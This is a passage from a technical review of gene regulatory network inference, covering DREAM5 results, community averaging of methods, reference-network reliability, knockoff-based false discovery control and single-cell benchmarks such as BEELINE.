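This explanation is plausible, but the yeast and *E. coli* datasets also differed. The yeast collection covered fewer conditions, and only three of its microarrays came from experiments that deleted or overexpressed a transcription factor, compared with 67 for *E. coli*. In addition, if some of the reference edges are wrong, or were inactive in the sampled conditions, those factors and their supposed targets would not vary together, whether or not the explanation is right. Marbach and colleagues acknowledge that poorer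 coverage of the yeast network may have contributed.

### Good and bad entries in every family

No family of methods was consistently better than the others. Two regression methods had the best AUPR on the simulated network. GENIE3 and the ANOVA-based method had the best on *E. coli*, and two methods that combined several approaches had the best on yeast. Overall scores also varied widely within families, with the eight regression methods ranging from third best in the contest to fourth worst, although most of them used some form of the Lasso.

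Marbach and colleagues attribute much of that spread to resampling. The best regression entries all refitted the model to many random subsets of the experiments and scored each edge by how often it appeared, while the worst fitted the model only once. A single Lasso fit is unstable and doesn't rank the many candidate edges whose coefficient is zero. Resampling gives edges selection frequencies, which can rank many more of them.

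The eight entries differed in many ways, so comparing them can't prove that resampling was the cause. Haury and colleagues tested resampling separately by changing only the number of resampling runs in TIGRESS. Its score on the simulated network rose with the number of runs and levelled off only above 5,000. In the contest, they had used 4,000 runs for that network and 1,000 for each of the others so that the program would finish within two days on a laptop.

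Their other experiments show that settings tuned on a simulated network can be a poor choice for real ones. After the contest, they chose the settings that worked best on the simulated network, which let each run select just two regulators per gene. TIGRESS then slightly outscored GENIE3 on that network but did a little worse than before on both *E. coli* and yeast. With 100 regulators per run instead of two, its *E. coli* score doubled and its yeast score was the best of any method they compared.

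### Characteristic errors

Although methods in the same family differed in accuracy, they tended to predict the same edges. Marbach and colleagues represented each method by its ranking of 1,175,525 candidate edges and used principal-component analysis to find the main ways the rankings differed. The first component mostly reflected overall accuracy. The second and third separated the methods into four clusters that roughly matched the families.

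To see what the clusters had in common, they compared the average rank a method gave the edges in each type of motif with the average rank it gave all other edges.

| Methods | Relative strengths | Relative weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, Bayesian networks | Cascades | Feed-forward loops, fan-ins, fan-outs |
| Mutual information, correlation | Feed-forward loops, fan-ins, fan-outs | False shortcuts along cascades |
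| Methods that use knockouts explicitly | Targets of the deleted factor, direction of edges between factors | False shortcuts along cascades |

The regression methods and Bayesian networks are biased because they tend to select regulators that contribute independently to a target. Bayesian networks were also less accurate than average. Marbach and colleagues suspect this is because Bayesian network searches take too long to repeat on many resampled data sets.

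Haury and colleagues used the older *E. coli* collection to examine the false edges that TIGRESS ranked near the top of its list. Far more of these edges than expected connected genes two steps apart in the reference network, and most of those pairs were siblings, meaning genes that share a regulator. Such an edge is wrong, but it does link genes that the cell controls together. Some of these edges may also be real interactions that nobody has tested.

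Knockouts helped most on *E. coli*, the data set with the most of them, but they also make the ranking there harder to interpret. *NIMEFI*, a paper on a later method, points out that the ANOVA-based method gave extra weight to experiments that had perturbed a transcription factor, whereas GENIE3 and TIGRESS ignored the descriptions of the experiments. The ANOVA-based method's lead on *E. coli* may therefore come as much from the additional information as from the statistics. Marbach and colleagues found that microarrays from drug treatments, environmental changes and time series were also informative, though less so than those from direct perturbations of a transcription factor.

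### The community network

A biologist studying a new organism can't know in advance which method will do best on it. Marbach and colleagues therefore combined the teams' predictions into a community network:

1. For each candidate edge, look up its rank in each of the 29 teams' lists.
2. Average the ranks.
3. Sort the edges by this average.

The procedure needs no reference network and gives good and bad teams equal weight. Compared with the 35 individual methods, the community network ranked first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast. No individual method was as consistent, and the community network had the best overall score by a wide margin. Combinations of five randomly chosen teams usually beat the individual methods, and combinations of 20 ranked first or second among their own members 98% of the time.

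Linde and colleagues note that combined predictions had matched the best individual ones since DREAM2. In *Quantifying the Multi-Scale Performance of Network Inference Algorithms*, Oates, Spencer and Amos (2014) scored the DREAM5 entries on features larger than single edges, such as whether a directed path of any length leads from one gene to another. The community network was again among the best.

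Averaging works because different methods make different mistakes. A false edge that one method ranks near the top for reasons of its own will usually have a poor rank elsewhere, while a true edge tends to rank fairly high in most lists. If the errors of M methods all have variance σ² and any two methods' errors correlate at ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / M]

With ρ = 0.3, for example, averaging three methods reduces the typical error to 73% of its original size, averaging six reduces it to 65%, and averaging 29 reduces it to 57%. Adding more methods cannot bring it below 55%, because averaging does not remove the error that the methods share. With ρ = 0.6, which might be the case within one family, averaging three methods only reduces the error to 86%.

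In the contest results, too, combining three methods from different clusters worked better than combining three from the same cluster. *ComHub* (Åkesson, Lubovac-Pilav and colleagues, 2021) used the DREAM5 predictions to estimate how many targets each transcription factor has, and found that averaging six methods gave 85% to 90% of the accuracy of using all 35.

Errors shared across methods are the main concern, because averaging does not remove them. If an unmeasured signal drives two genes together, correlation, mutual information, regression and random forests will all tend to connect them, and the average will rank that false edge near the top. If no experiment in the collection activates a factor, every method lacks the same information. The yeast results illustrate this limit. The community ranked well there, in sixth place, but even the leading methods were close to chance.

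The choice of methods to combine also matters. In *Harnessing Diversity towards the Reconstructing of Large Scale Gene Regulatory Networks*, Hase, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) added the six standard tools and three more methods to the 29 entries. The average of all 38 had an overall score of 30.2, well below GENIE3's 40.3. They blame weak methods that gave high confidence to many false edges. Marbach and colleagues had found that a community performs well only if poor methods make up no more than about a fifth of it.

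When Hase and colleagues averaged only the ten methods with the best AUPR on each network, the score rose to 56.2. Taking each edge's best rank among the ten, instead of its average rank, raised it to 74.9. Taking the best rank across all 38 methods scored just 10.4, because one bad method is enough to put a false edge at the top. However, Hase and colleagues chose the ten methods using the answers, which are not available for a new organism.

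As a substitute, Hase and colleagues suggest choosing methods that did well on a similar data set. They call two data sets similar if the same pairs of methods disagree on both. By this measure, *E. coli* and yeast correlate at 0.99, and each correlates with the simulated data at 0.81 to 0.87. The ten methods that were best on yeast generally did better on *E. coli* than the ten that were best in simulation, and the ten that were best on *E. coli* generally did better on yeast than the ten that were best in simulation.

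### Twenty-three of 53

A predicted edge missing from RegulonDB may be an error or a discovery. To find out how many were discoveries, Marbach and colleagues ran laboratory tests on 53 new edges from the *E. coli* community network. The edges came from five transcription factors (PurR, RhaR, CueR, MprA and GadE), none of which had been knocked out in the data the teams received.

Each factor has a chemical that activates it, such as copper sulfate for CueR. The researchers measured the expression of every predicted target with and without the chemical, in normal bacteria and in a strain that lacked the factor. They then divided the response in the normal strain by the response in the deletion strain. If copper raises a gene's expression sixfold in normal cells and 1.5-fold in cells without CueR, the ratio is 4. A ratio above 2 counted as strong support, and one between 1.8 and 2 as weak support.

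Twenty of the 53 edges had strong support and three had weak support, for a total of 43%. The results varied greatly by transcription factor. Ten of the 12 predicted targets were confirmed for PurR, which controls the synthesis of purines, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, but none were confirmed for RhaR, which controls the breakdown of the sugar rhamnose.

Marbach and colleagues attribute the contrast to the experimental conditions in the data. Many kinds of experiment affect purine metabolism, so the collection contained plenty of information about PurR. The cell breaks down rhamnose only when rhamnose is present, and no experiment in the collection had tested that condition. CueR fits this explanation less well, because four of its seven predicted targets were confirmed even though no experiment had tested copper. Marbach and colleagues still recommend that anyone assembling such a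 collection avoid concentrating on a narrow set of conditions.

The deletion strain rules out genes that respond to the chemical without the factor, but it can't separate direct from indirect regulation, because a gene that CueR controls through a second factor will also stop responding to copper in that strain. Marbach and colleagues say that the data support direct regulation, but that a further experiment would be needed to show physical binding. The 43% is also imprecise because it is based on only 53 edges. Even if the edges were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 31% to 57%, and edges that share a factor are not independent.

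### What 50% precision means

Marbach and colleagues cut the *E. coli* community network at 1,688 edges, where they estimate a precision of 50%. Recall must have been lower than the 41% these figures imply (844 of the 2,066 reference edges). A list that keeps its precision at or above 50% up to a recall of 41% has an AUPR of at least 0.20, but the best AUPR on *E. coli* was 0.12, and the community network came third. An AUPR of 0.12 allows a recall of at most about 24% at 50% precision, or some 490 known interactions.

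The discrepancy probably arose because the scorers ignored predictions about genes with no interactions in the reference network. The 50% then applies only to the edges they could check, which would be fewer than 1,000 of the 1,688.

These results are still encouraging for a laboratory looking for new interactions. Only about one candidate pair in 600 is a known interaction, so even if there were ten times as many real interactions as known ones, 53 pairs chosen at random would be expected to include less than one. The precision may also be higher than 50%, because that figure is only the share of checkable predictions that were already known. Experiments supported 43% of the new predictions tested. If 43% of all the new predictions are real, the overall precision is about 72%. That assumes the five factors are typical, and the results for RhaR and PurR show how much factors can differ.

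The network is much less useful as a map of the cell's regulation. It leaves out at least three-quarters of the interactions already known in *E. coli*, whose regulatory network is the best known of any free-living species. Åkesson and colleagues conclude from the low accuracy that individual predictions "cannot be trusted with any reasonable certainty" and suggest using inferred networks only to find the factors with the most targets. This is easier, but the results are still not very accurate. The predicted and known numbers of targets correlated at 0.71 on the simulated network and 0.38 on *E. coli*.

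*S. aureus* is closer to the cases where biologists would need such a method, because few of its interactions are known and this collection had no experiments that perturbed a transcription factor. Marbach and colleagues cut its community network at the same 1,688 edges. They give a precision of about 50% for both bacteria in their abstract, but write in the paper that it cannot be measured accurately for *S. aureus*. A comparison with a database of mostly computational predictions gave the network some support. The network also contained a cluster of 27 genes rich in known contributors to disease, including four toxin genes. Twenty of the 27 had no known function, and their place in the cluster suggests they may be worth testing for a role in infection.

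## How far the reference networks can be trusted

The low scores on *E. coli* and yeast could reflect weak methods, uninformative data or faulty reference networks. If a reference contains only half of a cell's real edges, a method whose predictions are all correct may appear to have a precision of about 50%. If it contains edges that the cell does not have, a perfect method will appear to miss real edges.

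### How researchers establish a reference edge

Curators build databases such as RegulonDB from published experiments. RegulonDB classifies evidence as strong if the purified transcription factor binds the DNA near a gene, or if mutating the binding site shows that the site matters. A sequence that merely resembles the factor's known binding sites is weak evidence. Some entries are based on changes in gene expression, so they are not fully independent of the data that inference methods use. Coverage also depends on which factors people have studied. *Global transcriptional regulatory network for Escherichia coli robustly connects gene expression* (Fang, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports that genome-wide studies of over a dozen major *E. coli* factors each increased the number of known binding sites for a factor by 74% to 400%.

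Most of those studies used chromatin immunoprecipitation (ChIP). Researchers chemically fix proteins to the DNA in cells, break the DNA into pieces, and use an antibody to pull out the pieces attached to one factor. They identify the pieces with a microarray (ChIP-chip) or by sequencing (ChIP-seq) and assign each binding site to a nearby gene. This shows where the factor binds under the conditions tested, but not whether the binding affects expression. In human cells the assignment is also uncertain, because a site can regulate a distant gene. Some stretches of DNA also attract many different factors. *CelEst*, a 2024 study of the worm *C. elegans*, found that leaving out these stretches improved its ChIP-based networks' performance on 90 experiments that had perturbed a factor.

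The third approach is to delete or suppress a factor and record which genes respond. Like the knockout scores used for inference, it mixes direct and indirect effects and can miss real edges. Deleting an important factor can also slow the cell's growth, which changes the expression of many genes. In *A Systems Biology Approach To Disentangle the Direct and Indirect Effects*, Iyer, Pal and Venkatesh (2023) had to separate such growth effects from direct regulation for three major *E. coli* factors.

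The choice of evidence makes a large difference. *Supplemental Table S5* (2022) gives the sizes of three reference networks for human embryonic stem cells:

| Evidence required | Factors | Edges | Edges per factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding (ChIP) | 57 | 279,501 | 4,904 |
| Response to knockdown | 96 | 103,446 | 1,078 |
| Both | 25 | 9,301 | 372 |

If the candidates are every possible pairing of a factor with a target in each network, a random ranking would have an AUPR of 0.29 against the first reference and 0.08 against the third. An AUPR of 0.25 would be worse than chance against the first reference but about three times the chance level against the third.

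### Binding against response

In yeast, most of the genes that a transcription factor binds usually do not respond when the factor is deleted, which suggests that most binding does not affect expression. *Dual threshold optimization and network inference reveal convergent evidence* (Kang et al., 2020) compared a ChIP-chip survey from 2004 with deletion experiments from 2014. The median factor bound 17 genes, the median deletion changed the expression of 318, and the median overlap was three. For 25 of the 97 factors, no bound gene responded. Inactive factors alone cannot explain the small overlap, because deleting a factor usually changed the expression of hundreds of other genes.

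The obvious remedy is to keep only the genes that are both bound and responsive. However, a gene that responds indirectly may also have a binding site that does nothing. Kang and colleagues derived a lower bound on the expected false discovery rate, the share of the selected genes that are not direct functional targets:

FDR ≥ (B − m/s)(R − m/s) / (G m)

Here B is the number of bound genes, R the number of responsive genes, m the number in both sets, G the total number of genes, and s the share of true targets that the overlap captures. Brackets with negative values are set to zero. With the median figures, s = 0.8 and about 6,000 yeast genes, the factor has at most 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 true targets, so at least 13.25 of the bound genes have non-functional sites and at least 314.25 of the responsive genes respond indirectly. If non-functional binding and indirect response are unrelated, 13.25 ×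 314.25 / 6,000 = 0.69 genes will be in both sets by chance, which is 23% of the three genes in the overlap.

Kang and colleagues accepted a factor only if its overlap could in principle capture 80% of the true targets with a false discovery rate of at most 20%, and was larger than expected by chance. Only 27 factors passed, which left 94% of yeast genes without an identified regulator.

Part of the problem is that each data set has its own arbitrary cut-off for "bound" or "responsive". Dual threshold optimisation chooses the two cut-offs together for each factor:

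1. Rank all genes by how strongly the factor binds near them, and separately by how strongly they respond.
2. For each pair of cut-offs, calculate the probability that two random sets of genes of those sizes would overlap at least as much.
3. Choose the pair with the lowest probability.
4. Repeat the search on 1,000 data sets with the genes shuffled, since the best of many cut-offs will look good even in random data. Accept the overlap only if fewer than 1% of random searches do as well.

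Better experiments also helped. In one newer data set, researchers switched on a factor and measured expression 15 minutes later, before many indirect effects could develop. For the factor Gln3, the share of all genes that responded fell from 43% in the deletion data to 24%, while the share of bound genes that responded rose from 53% to 60%. Kang and colleagues also processed the expression data with NetProphet 2.0, their own inference algorithm, which uses no binding data.

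| Yeast data and method | Factors accepted | Interactions | Genes with a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions, fixed cut-offs | 27 | 448 | 366 |
| Deletions and inductions, optimised cut-offs | 60 | 2,074 | 1,430 |
| The same, with NetProphet | 84 | 2,153 | 1,327 |
| The same, with newer binding assays added | 96 | 3,268 | 1,686 |

With one of the newer binding assays and the 15-minute data, an average of 62% of a factor's ten most strongly bound genes responded. Older experiments therefore explain some of the disagreement between binding and response, but not all of it, because many sites confirmed by at least two assays still had no detectable effect. In a human leukaemia cell line, the median share of bound genes that responded was below 0.5%.

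Acceptance is a weak standard because the formula gives only a lower bound on the FDR, and Kang and colleagues note that the genes bound by one factor can pass when compared with the genes that respond to a different factor. A reference that includes NetProphet's output would be a poor test of other inference methods, since it would favour those that analyse expression data in the same way.

### Is the *E. coli* network consistent with expression data?

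RegulonDB is based on much more detailed experiments than these genome-wide surveys. *E. coli gene regulatory networks are inconsistent with gene expression data* (Larsen, Röttger and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,503 RegulonDB interactions with the 805 *E. coli* microarrays from DREAM5. If a transcription factor's mRNA level reflects its activity, activators should correlate positively with their targets and repressors negatively.

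Larsen and colleagues also counted contradictions in 655 comparisons between a sample and an unperturbed reference. If an activator's mRNA goes up, for example, its target's should too. They classed a target as inconsistent only if none of its regulators could explain its behaviour, and they never treated a factor with unchanged mRNA as evidence against the network. They then repeated the count after rewiring the network at random, and again after giving each gene another gene's expression profile. Both procedures kept the number of connections of each node the same.

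| | *E. coli* | DREAM5 simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation, activators and targets | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Mean correlation, repressors and targets | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| Change in contradictions after rewiring | +1.6% | +52% |
| Change after exchanging profiles | −0.3% | +73% |

The test can recognise a correct network in simulated data, where mRNA levels follow the simulator's rules. On the real data, the curated network did no better than a random one. Targets with a single known regulator showed the same pattern, with mean correlations of 0.20 for activators and 0.19 for repressors.

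The curated edges may still be correct. Interactions with strong evidence contradicted the expression data in 159 of the 655 comparisons on average, and those with weak evidence in 164. If false edges were the main cause, the strongly supported interactions should have contradicted the data much less often. A more likely cause, which Larsen and colleagues also suggest, is that a factor's mRNA is a poor measure of its activity. For instance, when a signal inactivates a repressor that also represses its own gene, the repressor's mRNA rises together with that of its targets, so the two correlate positively.

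The average correlation for known pairs, 0.12, is still higher than the 0.02 for all possible pairs. Inference methods therefore have some association to detect in *E. coli*, as Marbach and colleagues had found, but the sign of the correlation is weak evidence of whether the factor activates or represses.

Fang and colleagues appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. They combined the strong interactions in RegulonDB with ChIP data for 15 groups of targets to predict the expression of 1,364 transcription units, groups of genes that the cell copies together. Their predictors were the mRNA levels of the known regulators and of sigma factors, proteins that guide the polymerase to particular genes, although the paper's title refers to transcription factor activities. For 86% of the units, the predictions were significantly better than those of models trained on shuffled expression profiles.

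That comparison shows only that the regulators' mRNA contains information about the targets. To test whether the network's specific edges mattered, Fang and colleagues replaced each unit's regulators with random ones. The real regulators did significantly better for only 14% of units, even though the researchers had excluded replacements that closely tracked the real regulators, which should have made the real network easier to distinguish. Many factors vary together across conditions, so the wrong factors often predict a gene as well as the right ones. Only 39 of 137 factors shared more mutual information with their own targets than with other genes. Fang and colleagues therefore largely agree with Larsen and colleagues on whether mRNA levels single out the known edges.

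### Recovering targets without the factor's mRNA

In *Reconstruction of Escherichia coli transcriptional regulatory networks via regulon-based associations* (2009), Zare, Sangurdekar and colleagues had already pointed out that the cell can control a transcription factor's gene separately from the factor's targets. They proposed estimating a factor's activity from groups of genes with a common regulator. A factor's regulon is the full set of genes it controls.

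Independent component analysis can find such groups without a list of known targets. It approximates the expression table X as a product:

X ≈ M A

Each column of M contains one weight per gene, and the genes with large weights form a set. The matching row of A gives the activity of that set in every sample. Many pairs of matrices would fit, and the algorithm finds the pair in which the columns of M are as statistically independent as possible. Researchers then compare each gene set with the known regulons.

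Sastry, Gao and colleagues used this method to recover many known regulons in *E. coli* (*The Escherichia coli transcriptome mostly consists of independently regulated modules*, 2019). *Machine learning uncovers independently regulated modules in the Bacillus subtilis transcriptome* reports 83 gene sets, 63 of which matched a known regulator. These sets implied 2,235 links between genes and regulators, of which 1,536 (69%) were already in the literature.

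These results are compatible with those of Larsen and colleagues because they test a different relationship. Suppose every target of a factor correlates at 0.8 with the protein's activity, but the factor's mRNA correlates with that activity at only 0.15. The targets will then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but with the factor's mRNA at 0.12. Component analysis will easily find the group of targets. A method that looks for the factor through its mRNA will probably miss the factor, and the sign of the weak correlation could easily be wrong.

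The success of component analysis is good evidence that many of the curated groups are real. It also suggests that the low *E. coli* scores in DREAM5 are due more to information missing from the expression table than to false edges in RegulonDB. But researchers identify a component's regulator by matching its genes to the curated list, so a gene set that matches nothing on the list still has no known regulator.

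Methods that take the network as given and estimate each transcription factor's activity are also not very reliable. *Estimation of Transcription Factor Activity in Knockdown Studies* (Trescher and Leser, 2019) tested four of them on experiments in human cells and *E. coli* in which one factor had been knocked down. That factor's activity should have changed the most, but it ranked in the top 5% in only 15 of 54 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. Neither ineffective knockdowns nor the particular network used could explain the poor results.

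A reference edge can also be correct but inactive in a given set of experiments. In *Predicting transcription factor activities from combined analysis of microarray and ChIP data*, the estimated activity of yeast transcription factors correlated significantly with the expression of 73% of 1,495 ChIP targets in one collection of microarrays, but only 32% of 2,535 in another.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

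A method can estimate how many of its edges are false before its list is scored. Kernfeld and colleagues (2024) did this with a technique called model-X knockoffs in *Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference*, then checked the estimates against reference networks.

For each candidate regulator, the technique generates an artificial variable, its knockoff. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other candidates as the original does, but the algorithm creates it without looking at the target gene. The rest of the procedure, set out in Stanford University's *The Methodology of Knockoffs*, is as follows:

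1. Fit a model that predicts the target from the originals and the knockoffs together, and score how important each variable is.
2. Subtract each knockoff's score from the original's to get W. For an irrelevant regulator, W is as likely to be negative as positive.
3. Find the smallest threshold *t* for which (1 + number of regulators with W ≤ −*t*) / (number with W > *t*) is no larger than the desired FDR.
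4. Report the regulators with W above *t*.

If 60 regulators have W above 2 and five have W of −2 or less, about five of the 60 are probably false. The formula gives a slightly more cautious estimate, 6 / 60 = 10%.

The cascade A→B→C shows why knockoffs are better than shuffled data for identifying direct regulators. A correlates with C at 0.64, while a shuffled copy of A correlates with nothing, so A looks like a direct regulator of C. A's knockoff has to correlate with B at 0.80, as A does, and therefore also correlates with C at 0.64, so A has no advantage over its knockoff and is excluded. B correlates with C at 0.80, but its knockoff can be constructed to reach only 0.48, so B still stands out. The comparison works with any measure of importance, so the effects do not have to be linear.

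But if the table omits B, A's knockoff is not built to reproduce A's correlation with B, so A easily scores higher than its knockoff. The same happens if an unmeasured signal drives both A and C. Under the definition in Stanford University's guide, A is a true discovery, because it provides information about C that the other measured variables do not. The guarantee covers statistical dependence among measured variables, which implies direct regulation only if no relevant cause is missing.

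When a reference is incomplete, the FDR among the edges it covers can differ from the FDR of the full list. Suppose a list of 1,000 edges has an FDR of 10%, and the available ChIP data cover 200 of them. Those 200 could include all 100 false edges or none, so their FDR could be anywhere from zero to 50% even if the estimate for the full list is right. Kernfeld and colleagues adjusted their procedure to estimate the FDR correctly against incomplete references. They also accounted for indirect effects, nonlinear responses and any covariates the user supplies. Even so, the observed FDR was higher than the reported one, both against ChIP data and other references. They conclude that unmeasured confounding is a major cause of false discoveries.

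The argument works by elimination, so it holds only if the alternatives have been ruled out. Knockoffs require a good model of how the candidate regulators vary together, and real edges missing from the ChIP data would also raise the observed FDR. Using several kinds of reference makes it less likely that one assay's errors explain the whole excess. Expression collections also show direct evidence of confounding. Fang and colleagues detected three unmodelled influences in their *E. coli* data, concentrated in samples from a single laboratory that may have used a different growth medium. On Kernfeld's blog, a post about measuring only RNA calls such missing layers "the number one limitation in causal network inference".

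### Methods that learn from the reference network

Supervised methods use the reference twice, once to train a model and once to test it. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, in which the researcher hides some known edges during training and checks whether the model predicts them. Petri, Altmann and colleagues (2015), in *Addressing false discoveries in network inference*, found that cross-validation can produce a high score even when the model has learned nothing about any particular factor.

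Researchers trained a separate classifier for each of 153 yeast factors to distinguish its known targets from other genes, using 2,442 microarrays and 24,462 known interactions. The cross-validated AUROC was 0.784. They then assigned the targets to factors at random and repeated the test. The AUROC was 0.5 for each factor taken separately, as expected for random targets, but 0.798 when they pooled the predictions for all factors.

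This happens because classifiers trained on many known targets tend to give every gene a higher score. Suppose factor 1 has 400 known targets among 1,000 genes and factor 2 has ten. Each classifier ranks its genes at random, but every score for factor 1 is higher than every score for factor 2. Most true edges belong to factor 1 and most false ones to factor 2, so a true edge usually outranks a false one, and the pooled AUROC is 0.80. This is Simpson's paradox, in which pooled data show a pattern that is absent from every group.

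The bias affects the predicted network as well as the score. When Petri and colleagues used one cut-off for all factors, chosen so that half of the predicted edges were already known, 72 of the 153 factors had no predicted targets. They estimated the false discovery rate at 22% overall and at 44% for Ste12, a factor with many known targets.

To correct for this, they trained the classifiers on random networks in which every factor kept its number of targets. From each real score, they subtracted the median random score for factors with that many targets, then divided the result by the difference between the highest and median random scores. A corrected score above 1 therefore means that the real score was higher than any of those random scores. At the same 50% share of known edges, the correction reduced the estimated FDR to 1.4% and gave predictions for 138 factors.

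The 1.4% refers only to edges that would score as highly if the known targets were random. It does not measure how many predicted edges affect expression. Petri and colleagues took their known interactions from binding assays, so a classifier could learn to predict binding accurately and still be wrong about regulation.

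## Accuracy and reproducibility with single-cell data

In the first broad comparisons, in 2018 and 2020, most network inference methods performed close to chance on real single-cell data. Researchers had hoped that single-cell experiments would end the shortage of samples, because one experiment can measure 20,000 cells. DREAM5's organisers had needed experiments from many laboratories to assemble 805 microarrays of *E. coli*.

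### Why 20,000 cells are not 20,000 experiments

Many zeros in a single-cell table come from mRNA that the experiment missed, a problem known as dropout. In *FlowGRN*, Tong and Pang (2026) attribute dropout to the experiment either failing to copy the mRNA into DNA or sequencing too few of the copies.

Dropout is especially harmful to methods that try to remove indirect edges. In the cascade A→B→C, suppose that cells contain ten mRNA molecules of each gene on average, with a standard deviation of five, and that the experiment detects each molecule with a probability of 10%. A cell with ten molecules of a gene will show none of them 35% of the time. Random detection also weakens every correlation:

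| | All molecules detected | 10% detected |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A–B and B–C | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Correlation of A–C | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Partial correlation of A–B given C | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Partial correlation of A–C given B | 0 | 0.11 |

The false edge now scores almost as high as the true ones. Measuring more cells would not correct this, as with other measurement noise. This may be why causal methods lost their advantage over plain correlation when Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues set 80% of their simulated values to zero.

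Imputation fills in zeros using similar cells. Because the filled-in values depend on the other genes in the table, it can create associations that were not there before. Tong and Pang therefore avoid imputation and compare two cells using only the genes detected in both.

Mixing cell types creates false edges even without dropout. Suppose genes A and C are unrelated within each of two equally common cell types, but both average two standard deviations higher in one type than in the other. Across the whole sample, their correlation is 0.5. Analysing each type separately removes this correlation, but leaves fewer cells for each analysis and relies on correct cell-type labels.

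Cells from one donor or culture dish also share a genetic background and an environment, so the formula for averaging inference methods applies here too. If the expression of a gene in two cells from the same donor correlates at 0.1, then 1,000 cells from that donor measure the gene's average across donors about as well as ten independent cells would, and adding more cells from that donor barely improves the estimate. A larger problem for network inference is that the data can't reveal the targets of a transcription factor that is inactive in every sampled cell, as happened with RhaR in DREAM5. Random differences between cells carry some information about regulation, but they can't replace measurements under new conditions.

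McCalla, Fotuhi Siahpirani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying strengths and weaknesses of methods for computational network inference*, used seven real data sets with between 163 and 36,199 cells. The number of cells was a poor guide to accuracy. When they held the number of cells constant, sequencing depth, which determines how much of each cell's mRNA the experiment detects, had a greater effect. They also found that imputation did not improve most methods and made some worse.

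### The first comparisons

Chen and Mar (2018), in *Evaluating methods of inferring gene regulatory networks highlights their lack of performance*, tested five general methods, including GENIE3, ARACNE and CLR, and three designed for single cells. Their two real data sets had 89 embryonic stem cells with 96 genes and 3,934 blood-forming cells with 33 genes. AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.56 on the first and from 0.52 to 0.59 on the second, where chance gives 0.5. The reference was a database of protein associations that covers many cell types and includes links that are not regulatory, so these scores alone do not prove that the methods failed.

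Simulation gave clearer evidence that dropout contributed to the poor accuracy. Chen and Mar simulated a 10-gene network in 1,000 cells with GeneNetWeaver, then set half of each gene's below-average values to zero. GENIE3's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.43. The general methods all did worse with dropout, although ARACNE and CLR were below chance even without it. With only ten genes, these scores depend heavily on a few edges.

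BEELINE, a larger benchmark from 2020, compared 12 methods on three kinds of data:

- six synthetic networks with simple shapes, such as a line, a cycle or a branching path
- four published models of development, including one of blood stem cells and one of the spinal cord
- five real data sets from human and mouse cells

Its developers wrote a new simulator for the first two kinds because GeneNetWeaver's data for the synthetic networks showed no visible developmental path. They divided each AUPR by that of a random list, so a ratio of 1 is no better than chance. On the simple linear network, ten of the 12 methods had a ratio above 2, but no method reached 2 on the network with three branches. The published models were harder still. GENIE3, GRNBoost2 and PIDC, a method based on mutual information among three genes at a time, had the best overall results, with ratios above 2.5 for the spinal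 cord. On a model of the developing cortex, however, only four methods beat chance, and these three did not.

For the real data, BEELINE's main score was early precision, which is the precision of a method's top *k* predictions for a reference with *k* edges, again divided by the chance level. Against ChIP-seq data from the same cell type, most ratios were close to 1 and none exceeded 1.5. Part of the reason is that some of these references were very dense. In the densest, 58% of candidate edges counted as true, so a perfect list would have a ratio of only 1.7. Density doesn't fully explain the low ratios, though, because a perfect list would have scored 12.5 on the sparsest reference, where 8% of candidate edges were true.

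Ratios were higher when measured against a database that includes functional links between genes, which suggests that many predicted edges were indirect. The simulations showed this more directly, since a large share of the false edges joined genes two steps apart in the true network.

### The cost of guessing the order of cells

Eight of BEELINE's methods needed cells ordered by time. Real experiments can supply only pseudotime, and *Single-cell network biology for resolving cellular heterogeneity in human diseases* (2020) notes that trajectory algorithms disagree, so the inferred network depends on which algorithm the analyst uses.

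BEELINE shows how much accurate time information can matter. The three most accurate methods on the synthetic networks, SINCERITIES, SCRIBE and SINGE, all use time, and they received the true simulation times. On the published models they used pseudotime instead, and their AUPRs were close to chance. The published models also had more complicated paths, so time information was not the only difference. BEELINE tested its effect separately by shuffling the true times on some of the synthetic networks. More severe shuffling generally lowered accuracy, most of all for these three methods.

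BEELINE therefore recommended PIDC, GENIE3 or GRNBoost2, which do not use time information. That recommendation does not seem to depend on one simulator. *GRouNdGAN* (2024) trains a neural network to generate realistic cells that follow a chosen regulatory network. On its simulated bone marrow cells, seven of BEELINE's methods ranked in the same order as on the published models, except that two swapped places.

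### Plain correlation and a few well-predicted factors

McCalla and colleagues started with 11 single-cell methods and two older ones, but dropped three that were too slow for large networks. They scored the rest against references from binding experiments, from perturbations of transcription factors, and from the overlap of the two. Plain Pearson correlation was among the best methods by every measure. SCENIC, run here with only its GENIE3 step, and MERLIN, an older method that favours groups of genes with common regulators, also performed consistently well. Overall accuracy was modest, and often close to chance.

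Results for individual factors were more encouraging. McCalla and colleagues called a factor "predictable" if its predicted and known targets overlapped more than expected by chance. A random network had at most one such factor, and usually none. Several methods found factors biologists would expect, such as Sox2 and Nanog in stem cells and NF-κB in immune cells. But an overlap can be statistically significant even when most predicted targets are wrong. The top 5,000 edges from the method SCRIBE included 14 of the 199 stem-cell interactions that the researchers had collected from the literature, and those from PIDC included nine.

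Researchers still report progress with newer methods. Tong and Pang's own method reconstructs continuous trajectories from the snapshots and then applies a version of GENIE3 designed for time series. It has the best average rank for precision on BEELINE's real data, although this test, like those in later work on DREAM5, was not blind.

### The same method on two data sets

If an inferred network describes a tissue, a second study of that tissue should give a similar network. Checking this doesn't require a reference network. Kang, Thieffry and Cantini (2021), in *Evaluating the Reproducibility of Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Inference Algorithms*, ran five methods on pairs of independent data sets and measured how many of the top 100,000 edges recurred. GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 were usually the most consistent.

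| Tissue | Cells in each data set | Shared edges, GENIE3 | Shared edges, GRNBoost2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 20,091 and 20,009 | 45.9% | 41.1% |
| T cells in colorectal cancer | 10,805 and 35 | 3.0% | 3.4% |

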